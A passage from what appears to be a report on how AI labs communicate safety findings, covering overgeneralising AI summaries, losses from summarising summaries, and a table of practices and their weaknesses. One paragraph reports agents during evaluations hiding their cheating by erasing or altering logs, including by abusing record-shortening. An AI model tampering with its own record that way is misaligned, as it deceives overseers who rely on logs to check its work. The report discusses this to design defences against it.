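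AI summaries have similar weaknesses. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the ten models tended to turn limited findings into broader claims, even when asked to be accurate. The odds of an overgeneralisation were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in human ones. Newer models may do better, and scientific papers differ from incident reports, but the same mistake would be dangerous in a lab. "The filter blocked all 20 attempts in English" could become "the filter works", which would mislead someone responsible for users in Japan.

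Errors can also build up when people summarise summaries. If a report passes through team, site and executive summaries, and each keeps a crucial detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the executive about 73% of the time (0.9³).

Models may interfere with the record. OpenAI found that during evaluations some agents tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their logs. One method was to abuse the process that shortens a long record so that the model can keep working. A lab should therefore store the original record where agents can't change it, and not rely on an agent's summary of what it did.

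To protect key details, software can copy the model version, confidence, affected sites and requested action word for word from the report form, and summarise only the background. The manager should be able to open the original with one click, and the sender should see the summary before it goes out. To test a summariser, a lab could give it 50 old findings in which one detail changed the decision and count how often the summary keeps that detail. The test should include findings written in every language the lab's staff use.

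### Matching practices to failures

The table lists the failure each practice is best suited to preventing, and how the practice itself is most likely to fail.

| Failure | Practice | Evidence | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the danger | Automated monitoring | Labs' own accounts and replays | Misses what nobody designed it to detect; false alarms |
| A reader misjudges the meaning or urgency | Standard report and severity levels | Indirect, from hospital handovers | Staff exaggerate or understate the level |
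| The sender doesn't know who is affected | Register that links safeguards to decisions | NASA shows how registers fail; this design is untested | Teams don't keep the links up to date |
| A warning gets lost between shifts or sites | Spoken handover in which the receiver repeats the main points | Nine-hospital study, without a comparison group | Sites have no working hours in common |
| Nobody is awake to respond | On-call rota across sites | Google's description of its own practice | The person on call can't judge the finding |
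| Another site can't understand or use the knowledge | Liaisons and staff exchanges | Studies of product development and of practices moving within firms | The contact leaves or loses touch |
| A team reports a repair that is incomplete | Confirmation by the sender or another team | OpenAI's late discovery of a running model | The checker tests only the obvious case |
| A procedure exists but staff don't use it | Unannounced drills that start with an ordinary employee | Google's description of its own practice | Staff mistake a real warning for a drill |
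| Related clues stay in separate records | Search across teams and sites | Untested; plausible from OpenAI's three sightings | Missing records or access restrictions |
| A manager sees only a misleading summary | Key fields copied word for word, with the original attached | Columbia, and tests of AI summaries | The manager doesn't open the original |
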